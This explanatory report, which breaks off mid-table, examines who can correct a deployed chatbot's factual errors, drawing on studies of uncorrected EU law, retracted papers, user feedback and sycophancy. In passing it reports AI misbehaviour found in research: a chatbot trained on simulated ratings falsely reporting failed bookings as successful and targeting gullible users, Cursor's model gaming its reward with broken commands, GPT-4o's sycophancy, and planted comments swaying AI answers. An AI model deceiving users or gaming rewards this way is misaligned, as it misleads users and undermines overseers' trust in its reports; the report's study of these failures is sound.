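# Who should be trusted to correct a deployed model's factual beliefs

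## Where a deployed model's facts come from and who can change them

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these models. People constantly ask chatbots factual questions, and some of the answers are wrong. Often the first person to notice is a user who knows the subject. What that user can do about it depends on where the wrong answer came from and who can change it there.

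EU Regulation 10/2011 governs plastics that touch food. As first published, a point in its Annex III said that a test with simulant D2, a vegetable oil that stands in for fatty food, was not mandatory. The EU later issued a corrigendum, an official notice of what the text should have said, and under the corrected text the test is mandatory. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, asked five models whether the test is mandatory, without giving them any documents. All five said it is not.

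Suppose a packaging engineer who knows the corrigendum tells the chatbot that it is wrong, and the chatbot's next reply agrees. A second engineer then asks the same question in a new chat and gets the old answer. *ChatGPT Acknowledges Giving Inaccurate Answer on Important Topic*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes a similar exchange. By the end of the conversation, ChatGPT had agreed that its first answer was flawed, and the user wanted somewhere to report the error so that the model would stop giving it. What would have to change for the next person to get the right answer?

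### Four places an answer can come from

Gracia's five models could answer only from their weights, the numbers that training sets and that hold what a model has learned. Developers train models on text from the web and from specialised sources. If that text includes the regulation as first published, without the corrigendum, the model is trained on the error. Gracia looked for such errors in EurlexResources, a public dataset of EU law for training legal models. For 1,989 of the 2,082 corrections the search could test (95.5%), the dataset still contained the erroneous wording, though this figure depends on a search rule that Gracia lengthened after the first version failed a check. A bad source is therefore a likely explanation for the wrong answer about simulant D2, but it is unproven. When Gracia compared a model trained on this kind of legal data with its base model, the legal model showed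 no greater preference for the erroneous wordings.

An answer can also come from retrieval, which means fetching documents when a question is asked so that the model can answer from them. Some Gemini answers draw on Google Search results, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Gracia tested something close to retrieval by showing the same models both versions of each passage and asking which one applies. Given only the two passages, they picked the corrected one 53% of the time, which is about chance. When each passage also had its date and a label marking it as original or corrigendum, the four larger models picked the corrected one in 99–100% of cases, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, did so in 65%. The test was easy because the label nearly reveals the answer. Still, an error in the weights need not reach the user if the model is given the right document with a label that identifies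 it.

The other two sources are text that the product adds to a conversation. Stored memory is a set of notes that the product keeps about one user and adds to that user's later chats. The operator's instructions, which developers call the system prompt, are text that the company running the product places before every conversation.

| Source of the answer | Who can change it | How soon | Who gets the new answer |
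|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer; if the weights are downloadable, anyone, in their own copy | Weeks or months for a new version, about a day to go back to an old one | Every user of that version |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever publishes the page; the search provider or developer, by filtering | When the retrieval system picks up the change | Users whose question brings up that page |
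| Stored memory | The user | The next chat | That user |
| Operator's instructions | The company running the product | Hours | Every user of the product |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the source for the timings for weights and instructions. It describes a faulty update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version that was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Late on Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. New versions came more slowly, with five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

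A factual error is harder to fix. OpenAI had a good earlier version to return to, but a model that has learned the wrong rule about simulant D2 probably has no earlier version with the right one, so someone has to train a new version. An operator can change the system prompt quickly, but it has little room. Its text goes in front of every user's question, relevant or not, so nobody would want to keep thousands of corrections in it.

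Outsiders have the most power over retrieved documents. Anyone who can publish or edit a page that the retrieval system picks up can change answers without the developer's permission, whether they are a regulator posting a corrected text or a spammer. Cornell Tech researchers found that a single planted comment can change what an AI recommends, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search. But publishing correct information doesn't guarantee that models will use it. When Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, multiple models gave misinformation both before and after the charity had written about that material. A persistent error is a wrong answer that a model keeps giving after someone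 has published or reported the correct information.

Users have real control over memory, but a correction saved there does the least for anyone else. OpenAI lets users delete individual memories, and temporary chats neither create nor update them, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. The first engineer could save a note about the corrigendum and never see the error again, but the second engineer would still get it. *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a Gradient Flow newsletter article on systems that learn after release, describes the usual outcome, in which someone patches the prompt and closes the ticket, and the same class of mistake eventually comes back.

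### Learned errors and invented answers

A model's factual belief is the answer it gives consistently to a factual question, however the question is worded. This definition describes behaviour and doesn't imply consciousness. To find out whether a model believes that the D2 test is optional, a tester can ask in separate chats whether the test is mandatory, whether a manufacturer may skip it, and which tests the annex requires. A wrong answer that keeps coming back is a learned error, but if the answers vary, the model has no belief on the point and each answer is made up.

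The errors in Gracia's legal data come from the original official text, which is still online, so a reader who checks the model against it will find the same wrong wording and take it as confirmation. The title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the charity's AI benchmark, refers to unstable answers.

The distinction matters because the repairs differ. One can contradict a learned error with a better source. Correcting an invented answer fixes one attempt and leaves the next free to go wrong in some other direction, so it makes more sense to have the model look the matter up or say that it does not know. (Only one of the 295 answers in Gracia's test was an explicit admission of not knowing.)

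Telling a learned error from a guess requires asking the same question repeatedly, and Gracia put each of 59 questions to each model only once. In 167 of the 295 answers, the models gave neither the published nor the corrected version. In the other 128, they gave the erroneous version 45% of the time. In the side-by-side test without labels, the larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second. Much of this looks like guessing, but all five models agreed on nine questions, six correctly and three incorrectly, which is more agreement than independent guesses would readily produce. Simulant D2 is therefore a good candidate for a learned error, and asking about it in a few different wordings would settle whether it is one.

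### Four kinds of claim

How hard a correction is to check depends on its subject. Outsiders can check facts such as the melting point of lead, the year of a treaty or the corrected wording of a regulation against a record that will very probably be the same next year.

Other facts change with time, such as who runs a company or how much a state benefit pays. The model's answer may have been right when the developer gathered the training text, and a correction made today will also become outdated. The standing of a scientific paper can change too. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 papers that journals have since retracted. For 79% of a sample of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

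Contested claims are claims that informed people disagree about after seeing much the same evidence, such as the death toll of a recent war or the effect of a minimum wage on jobs. A user who reports an "error" in such a claim may be reporting one side of a dispute.

Claims about a private person often can't be checked against a public record. The person concerned knows the answer best but also has the strongest motive to misstate it. In *I am looking for a way to report misinformation*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user wrote that ChatGPT named someone else as the founder of the user's company, and asked how to fix it. Another member suggested the thumbs-down button. The user may well be right, but readers of the thread can't tell, and OpenAI would have to ask for documents to find out.

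### The stages of a correction

A correction is a claim that a specific model answer is wrong, ideally with a replacement and evidence. The process starts with submission, when the engineer sends in the correction about simulant D2. Verification means checking it against evidence independent of the person who submitted it, in this case by finding the corrigendum in the EU's Official Journal. If forty other people have rated the same answer, some of them favourably, aggregation combines their reports into one judgment. A person or body with authority then settles any remaining dispute through adjudication. Installation puts the accepted correction into the weights, the retrieved documents, a memory or the operator's instructions. If the correction later proves false or breaks something else, rollback restores the earlier state.

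Different parties can submit, verify, adjudicate and install corrections. Users see the errors, so they are the natural people to submit corrections. Volunteers can verify many claims where the evidence is public, and experts can read a corrigendum that a volunteer would misread. The person concerned may have the only evidence about a private fact. Another model can check claims in bulk, as Claude did for Gracia, carrying out all the readings and judgments in the study. A law student reviewed the examples, but Gracia names the lack of human review for the remaining cases as the main limit of the work. Courts and regulators can adjudicate. The privacy group Noyb took a complaint about ChatGPT's inaccuracies to the Austrian regulator, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’* (2024). Only the developer can install a correction in the weights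 of a model that it keeps on its own servers, but that access is no reason for it to do the verifying and adjudicating as well.

### What developers say happens to a report

For most users who spot an error, the only obvious way to report it is with the rating buttons under the answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each describe what they do with a rating, but they give far more detail about how they store it than about whether they check that the user is right.

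OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that a thumbs up or down allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. People can use a separate form to report content that may break OpenAI's terms or the law. In the form's instructions, OpenAI says its Model Quality team "may" review reported domains and apply filters so that ChatGPT does not rely on unreliable sources. Such a filter would correct what ChatGPT retrieves without changing the model's weights.

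According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years after a user gives a rating, removes the link to the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it. Opting out of training does not exclude conversations that the user has reported. Anthropic kept this rule in the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, according to a comparison of policy versions by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

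According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, specially trained teams review feedback, and Google keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years. Google adds in its privacy notice that human reviewers read a subset of chats, assess whether the responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to help its models respond better. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to describing verification, but Google does not say what the reviewers check an answer against. For example, a reviewer who looked up Regulation 10/2011 as first published would mark the wrong answer about simulant D2 as right.

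Gomez's *How can I report incorrect or inaccurate answers?* tells users of Perplexity's AI search engine to send the query's URL, a description of the error and the result they expected. It lists misinformation and outdated information among the problems the company looks for. Such a report contains everything a correction needs except evidence.

In these documents, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not say whether anyone checks a report against outside evidence, how staff weigh conflicting reports, or how long a repair takes. They also do not promise to tell the user the outcome. All three companies may check reports carefully, but the engineer could find out only by asking the chatbot again in a few months.

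People who find errors about themselves have somewhat more recourse, because privacy law in many places gives them a right to correction. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, warns users not to rely on the factual accuracy of its models' output and promises to consider correction requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025) promised a "reasonable effort" but warned that a correction may not always be possible, and ConductAtlas (2026) found the same clause in force in May 2026. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic also commits to responding to verifiable requests within a month, or up to three months if they are complex, where EU or UK data protection law applies.

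OpenAI also reports that it received 76,626 correction requests in 2024 and completed 75,560 of them in whole or in part, responding in under 72 hours on average (*California privacy rights reporting*, 2026). It does not separate requests to correct what ChatGPT tells people from requests to fix a user's own account details, so the counts don't show how many times it corrected ChatGPT's answers. Changing an email address in an account is much easier than correcting what a model says.

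## What errors cost when they are not corrected

The simulant D2 rule should be easy to correct, because the EU has admitted the mistake and published the right wording. If models still give the old rule, a correction from an ordinary user, who has no official standing, is unlikely to reach them without help. Gracia built the October 2026 study around official corrections like the EU's.

### Official corrections that never arrived

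Gracia took corrections from EU corrigenda, retractions of scientific papers, and verified errata from the RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical standards. Gracia then searched four public training datasets for the uncorrected versions. Gracia preregistered the study by writing down each step's question, data, measures and expected results before running it, and timestamped the files in the Bitcoin blockchain. For three steps the timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the only evidence that those plans came first is Gracia's own logs. Six controls failed, and Gracia reports them all.

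For 95.5% of testable EU corrections, EurlexResources still had the erroneous text because the dataset holds EU acts as first published. Gracia found no corrigendum among the 337,204 documents checked, so the errors did not remain because someone had weighed them against the corrections and chosen wrongly.

Many of these errors are trivial, but in a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a provision. Scope is the most debatable category, and excluding it leaves only 20. Claude classified the corrections and did the rest of the study's reading. Of the 46, 21 came from acts still in force, which suggests about 400 serious errors in current law in this dataset alone, though the margin of error is wide.

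| Text | As first published | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 2002/15/EC, French version | Records kept for at least one year | At least two years |
| Directive 2014/95/EU, Italian version | Average headcount equal to 500 | Average headcount above 500 |
| Regulation 767/2008, Italian version | The Commission keeps the records | The Management Authority keeps them |
| RFC 1534, an internet standard | DHCP message type option is 51 | The option is 53 |

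Gracia asked the five models 59 questions drawn from the serious EU corrections. When the models committed to one version, they gave the erroneous one 45% of the time, though with so few questions the true rate could be from 31% to 60%. The rate was 53% for scope corrections and 32% for the rest. The 32% figure is therefore the safer guide to how often a model will get something like a retention period wrong, but it is based on only 50 answers.

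These figures don't show that the datasets caused the wrong answers, and Gracia found no effect when testing this directly. The study also has no control questions about passages that nobody corrected, so the models may be just as unreliable on EU law in general. Every EU correction in the study concerns a single language version. The other versions were presumably right from the start, so a model may well have read the correct rule in another language. The short prompt also pushed the models to answer, and products that search the web may do better. Gracia has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops knowledge tools for businesses.

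### What a label adds

The side-by-side test gives a better idea of what the models lacked. Adding dates and a label for the corrigendum raised the four larger models from about chance to nearly perfect. When Gracia added only the name of the act and the location of the passage, it made no difference.

Gracia showed each pair of passages in both orders. The four larger models chose the same version both times for 44 of 236 pairs without labels and 235 with them. Labels also helped when a model had earlier given the erroneous answer from its weights. In those cases, the models chose the corrected passage 48% of the time without labels and 91% with them.

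The missing information was therefore metadata, such as a document's date and whether something has replaced it. The institutions already publish this. The EU's legal website links acts to their consolidated versions, the RFC Editor's errata are machine-readable, and Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, provides data on retractions. Whoever builds a training dataset could add a field to each document that points to its correction, and then drop, replace or flag the outdated text. This looks like less work than retraining a model to remove errors one by one. But Gracia put the label in the prompt and did not measure its effect in training data. Someone must also have the authority to attach the label. The EU can do that for its own regulations, but most of what people ask chatbots about has no official corrector.

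### Error rates in deployed assistants

Gracia tested models on their own, but most people use products that can also search the web. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

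That figure includes answers that cited a poor source or left out context, though it is often quoted as an error rate. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems was 20%, and it varied little between the four assistants but far more between questions. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, against 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

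The BBC had run a smaller study about six months earlier. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, and the share with significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%. The two rounds used different product versions and somewhat different methods, so the results are better evidence that these shares fell than of how much they fell.

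*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search over two weeks in February 2026. The 2,100 multiple-choice questions covered same-day BBC reporting in six languages. The best system, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right, GPT-5 got 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini got 69.0%. Real users don't get answer options, and when the researchers removed them in a one-day check, accuracy fell by 16–17 percentage points on average.

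Over 70% of the errors came from retrieval. In one example from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the team's own summary, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant mariners at 7%, but a model answered 10% after finding an English-language industry page that gave 10–12%. Accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with 89–91% elsewhere, and for questions in Hindi the models cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. Correcting the weights would not fix an error like the one about mariners, because somebody would have to change what the search finds.

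The same chatbots did much worse when a question contained a small mistake, such as a wrong attribution. Accuracy among four leading models fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. This seems to conflict with the results of an August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that they put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

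The results may differ because prominent propaganda attracts published rebuttals that a chatbot can retrieve, while nobody publishes a rebuttal of a detail that one user has misremembered. The technology has probably improved as well. A year earlier, NewsGuard had found false information in one in three answers from ten chatbots, according to *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025), but the questions and the set of chatbots were different.

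For its benchmark, the charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and rated the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But chatbots repeatedly gave outdated policies and figures as current, and presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

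### Retracted research

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice that anyone can look up. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three downloadable models, working offline, about 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. In 82–88% of cases, the models answered that the paper had not been retracted. All three correctly identified the same 14 papers as retracted, compared with about one expected by chance, so they had learned something about which papers were retracted. When asked about sound papers, they called them retracted in about 0.1% of answers.

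Thelwall also tested whether the models could identify a bad paper by reading it. When asked whether papers in eight journals contained clear errors of method, the models answered yes for most of the papers in every journal, and one model did so for nearly all of them. A model that finds clear errors in most papers can't work out which ones a journal has withdrawn, so it needs the withdrawal notice.

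Deployed tools can look for retraction notices but often don't. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* reports a test of nine free tools, in which the best, ChatGPT 5, handled 8 of 15 retracted papers correctly. Three tools sold specifically for scientific work did not produce one fully correct set of answers. *AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test with one question on each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted work, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which paper a question was about, so the ranking partly reflects skill at finding papers, which makes the results worse when the tool misses the retraction.

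### Who asks, what they risk and whether they notice

The harm an error does depends partly on how many people ask the question, but also on what they might do if they believe the answer. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents worldwide used chatbots for news, up three points in a year, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). In May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis had died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in answers that the EBU collected, and Copilot's answer even included the date of his death. Many people might ask who the pope is, but most of them would notice this mistake and lose nothing. Very few people ask about simulant D2, but one who believes the wrong answer may skip a mandatory safety test.

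In a September 2025 survey of 4,189 UK adults by Which?, a British consumer organisation, about one in five AI users always or often relied on AI for medical advice, one in six for financial advice and just over one in ten for legal advice. Some of the errors that Which? found would cost a user money, such as Copilot's claim that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed, and ChatGPT's claim that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to the Schengen area. In the EBU study, an answer from Perplexity described surrogacy as illegal in Czechia, where the law neither bans nor expressly permits it. Some errors harm people who did not ask the question, such as those who have sued over false statements about themselves.

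Whether a user can notice the error matters at least as much. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, found that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems partly "because they overlook cues signalling errors". Chatbots give few such cues. In the EBU study, the assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

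Even careful users can miss an error like the one about simulant D2, because the regulation as first published seems to confirm it. If a system relies on users to report errors, the reports will be mostly about mistakes that people can see, and an error like this one may do harm for years without being reported.

### How errors get copied

An uncorrected error can harm more people once it is copied, because the copies reach new readers and can enter the next round of training data. Gracia drew 400 retracted papers at random and found 397 of them in a public index. Of those 397, 212 (53%) were cited by at least one other work a year or more after their retraction. Gracia could confirm 24 of these late citations by reading them. None mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. Twenty-four citations are too few to give a rate, and the reading failed its control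 check.

Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, found that about 220,000 of 10.5 million biomedical papers (2.1%) cited retracted work. Journals later retracted 0.27% of the papers with one such reference, compared with 0.035% of those with none. Citing a retracted paper is therefore a warning sign, but nearly all the papers that do so remain unretracted, and many of them may mention the retracted result only in passing.

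AI systems that write research could add to this. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring such systems by taking the share of their supporting citations that point to retracted work without a warning and subtracting it from 1. Retractions are rare, so a system that cites broadly might score about 0.998 without checking for them. The score becomes informative on contested or fraud-prone topics, where retracted papers cluster.

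People already publish AI-written text, which developers may later collect as training data. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9% of new articles were at least partly AI-generated. If some of those articles contain a model's mistakes, a later model trained on them can learn those mistakes. Gracia considers this plausible for errors about EU law but did not measure it.

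Gracia did find evidence of the earlier steps, in which errors spread to web pages and training data. For 60 of 2,321 verified errata to internet standards, the uncorrected passage appeared in a sample of web pages that developers use for training, on pages collected more than a month after someone had reported the error. The corrected wording appeared in later pages for only two of the 60. The count of 60 depends heavily on the date used, and under a stricter rule only two errata qualify. For EU law, at least 124 of 1,764 errors had copies on the web, and about nine in ten of these were outside EU websites, where publishing a corrigendum does not change the text.

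## What user feedback does and does not say about truth

The packaging engineer who spots the wrong answer about simulant D2 could press thumbs down, rephrase the question, say the answer is wrong, write out the correct rule, or cite the corrigendum. All five show that the user was dissatisfied, but they differ a lot in what they reveal about the answer's accuracy.

### Five signals

A thumbs-down applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't show whether the user disliked a fact, the tone or the length. Approval is no easier to interpret. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a small fact-check of chatbot conversations, in which 9 of the 12 responses that made factual claims contained an error. Users did not always notice the errors, and two of them picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed accurate answers about Covid vaccines as propaganda. Liu, Zhang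 and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that some users praised models for meeting requests that the models should have refused.

A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that a model's answer is correct, because users who believe a wrong answer would have no reason to complain. In an experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

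A user may rephrase a question because they spotted an error or because their first wording was vague. Rewording can also draw out a better answer. *ChatBench* (2025) examined questions that a model alone answered correctly less than 10% of the time. In the conversations where users still reached the right answer, GPT-4o had supplied it 49% of the time. If the answer changes with the wording, the developer has found a contradiction worth checking, but the rephrasing doesn't show which answer is right.

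A user's objection to a chatbot's claim probably contains some information about accuracy, but it may contain more about what the user already believed. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined real conversations in which a chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user held. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. Whether the chatbot was right made less difference. Users disputed 19% of the challenges that an AI judge rated correct and 24% of those it rated incorrect. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and a second AI judge's labels on a smaller sample gave a wider gap, 14% against 27%.

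A written correction is much more useful because it gives the developer a specific claim to check. A source also shows the checker where to look, but it may itself be wrong, as Regulation 10/2011 was when first published.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o, which made the model more sycophantic, added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not isolate how much the ratings contributed, though it said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

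OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new version. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, so a model trained to earn approval was likely to do well. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and withdrew it days later.

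OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and let concerns about hallucination or deception block a launch even when user trials look good. Its account mostly describes how GPT-4o flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and does not report whether the model also got more facts wrong.

### Why approval and accuracy come apart

People rate an answer on what they can see when they read it. In 2024, the year before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* described small models trained on ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, a chatbot's ticket-booking tool always failed. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, which earned good ratings because the users couldn't see the failure.

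In other runs, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. The models learned to give harmful answers to that group and behaved normally with everyone else, so their scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed. Using another model to remove harmful examples from training helped only sometimes. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking. The researchers wrote the gullible users' characters themselves, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it would happen with real people.

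A mild preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse preference tuning, which makes responses that people rated well more likely. In the idealised case, the tuned model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

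where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before tuning, $r$ is the reward learned from people's ratings, and $\beta$ is how hard training pushes towards that reward. Suppose that a user says the D2 test is optional, and that the untuned model agrees in 30% of its responses. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting the user, the share of responses that agree rises to 54% at $\beta = 1$ and 76% at $\beta = 2$. The formula has no term for truth, so accuracy counts only to the extent that raters reward it.

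Their general result is that tuning increases agreement with false beliefs when the untuned model's agreeing responses tend to earn more reward than its other responses. Tuning cannot amplify agreement if the untuned model never agrees. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop tuning from making sycophancy worse. But they define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, so to measure it someone must first know which beliefs are false.

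### Pushback within one conversation

When a chatbot gives in to an objection, only that conversation changes. Most experiments on user pushback measure this temporary yielding.

A model that never changes its answer can't accept a true correction, so a fair test has to count both the right answers a model abandons and the wrong ones it corrects. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models multiple-choice questions, then told them that the user doubted the answer, whether or not it was right. When allowed a full reply, Qwen3-4B abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. When Lee cut its replies off at 96 tokens (words or parts of words), it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers.

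Whether the doubt improves accuracy overall depends on how often the model was already right. If that share is $a$, and the model repairs a share $c$ of its wrong answers and abandons a share $k$ of its right ones, accuracy changes by $(1-a)c - ak$. Accuracy therefore rises only when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. Qwen3-4B started at 66%, below its threshold of 76%, and gained 5.7 points. On an easier test it started at 86% and still gained, because it abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers. Larger models may have quite different rates.

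Lee's challenge gave the models no new information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, suggested specific answers and varied the stated source. Half of the suggestions would have corrected a wrong answer, and the other half would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. When the suggestions came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When they came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted only 27%, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%, so Opus 5's lower rate with users does not show that it is the safer model. System prompts that warned models against sycophancy also made them less responsive to trustworthy sources.

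The models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy, but they had no other evidence of that record. Most of them shifted their answers nearly as much when a user reported a lookup result as when the lookup tool returned it. So within a conversation, an invented source may influence a model about as much as a real one.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, and the models still yielded to the user's false belief about as much. This is evidence against the idea that models yield only to please the reader, although training on approval may still have strengthened the tendency.

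*Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) tested whether seven models push back when a user's first message contains a false statement, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Some prompts asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student asked for study resources about it or a professor asked for academic papers. The models objected to the statement in 65.3% of their answers to students and professors, and generally did so more often when asked directly. When they objected, they tended to tell professors less often than students that the statement was simply false, and used softer wording instead. The models could not check that anyone was a professor. The students and professors also asked for different things, so the claimed title may not explain the whole difference.

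Readers often miss a correction that is worded softly. In a study with 300 crowdworkers, English speakers rated false statements as inaccurate only 28.7% of the time after reading answers that objected indirectly, and 46.7% of the time after an explicit refutation. The Chinese speakers' results followed a different pattern. A user who misses the objection might report a model's correct answer as an error.

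### Training on what users write back

Yielding can affect everyone if the developer later trains on the conversation. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used two methods to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with user messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

The first method, user-guided rewrites, uses follow-up messages that ask for something better. These made up 26.5% of all user messages. The model rewrites its earlier answer in response, and training then makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. The second method, user-based rewards, also works when the user never followed up. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a separate reward model scores each one using a summary of that user's past preferences. Training then favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. Neither method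 checks anything against outside evidence.

Ten human judges preferred the trained models to the original in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons, but this again measures approval. A separate experiment on mathematics provides better evidence about accuracy. Simulated users pointed out where 10,000 faulty solutions went wrong, without giving the right answers. After training on rewrites of those solutions, the model's average score on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. So feedback can make a model more accurate even when it only points out errors. The complaints were reliable here, though, because human annotators had already marked the faulty steps.

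Jin and colleagues had to filter real conversations heavily, discarding any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. User-guided rewrites improved results on their test of real users' requests by 23.4 points with the filter and by only 2.5 without it. The filter greatly improves quality, but a fluent rewrite that adopts a user's false claim could still pass it.

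A few bad labels can matter a lot. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found no explicit feedback in about 82%, negative feedback in 17% and positive feedback in 1%. Some of the negative feedback came from users complaining about correct refusals. The researchers fixed only about 572 such cases in their full training set of about 186,000 examples, but without that step, their smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Those users were presumably just annoyed, whereas people who abuse ratings on purpose could choose their targets.

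Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewrite. Their method shows the model the user's follow-up and measures how much less or more likely each word of its original answer becomes. Training then adjusts the weights to shift those probabilities in the same direction, so whatever influenced the model within the conversation also influences its later answers. Qwen3-8B's instruction-following scores improved, while its score on a knowledge test hardly changed (62.5% to 63.3%). The researchers acknowledge that the method can't by itself tell benign signals from adversarial ones. It would presumably also have trouble telling honest mistakes from accurate corrections, and a model that readily accepts users' suggestions would learn from both true and false ones.

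Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains a deployed model on user reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version of its Composer model every five hours, far faster than OpenAI updated GPT-4o. In a trial, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. Composer also learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the system discarded examples with broken commands instead of penalising them. Cursor found and fixed this. Coding is a favourable case for learning from user feedback, though, because bad code tends to fail or get deleted, whereas a wrong fact may go unnoticed.

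### What a correction report should contain

To check a correction, someone needs details that a rating leaves out. The packaging engineer's report might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full answer | "Does Annex III of Regulation 10/2011 require the test with simulant D2?", with the chatbot's answer pasted in | Repeating the test |
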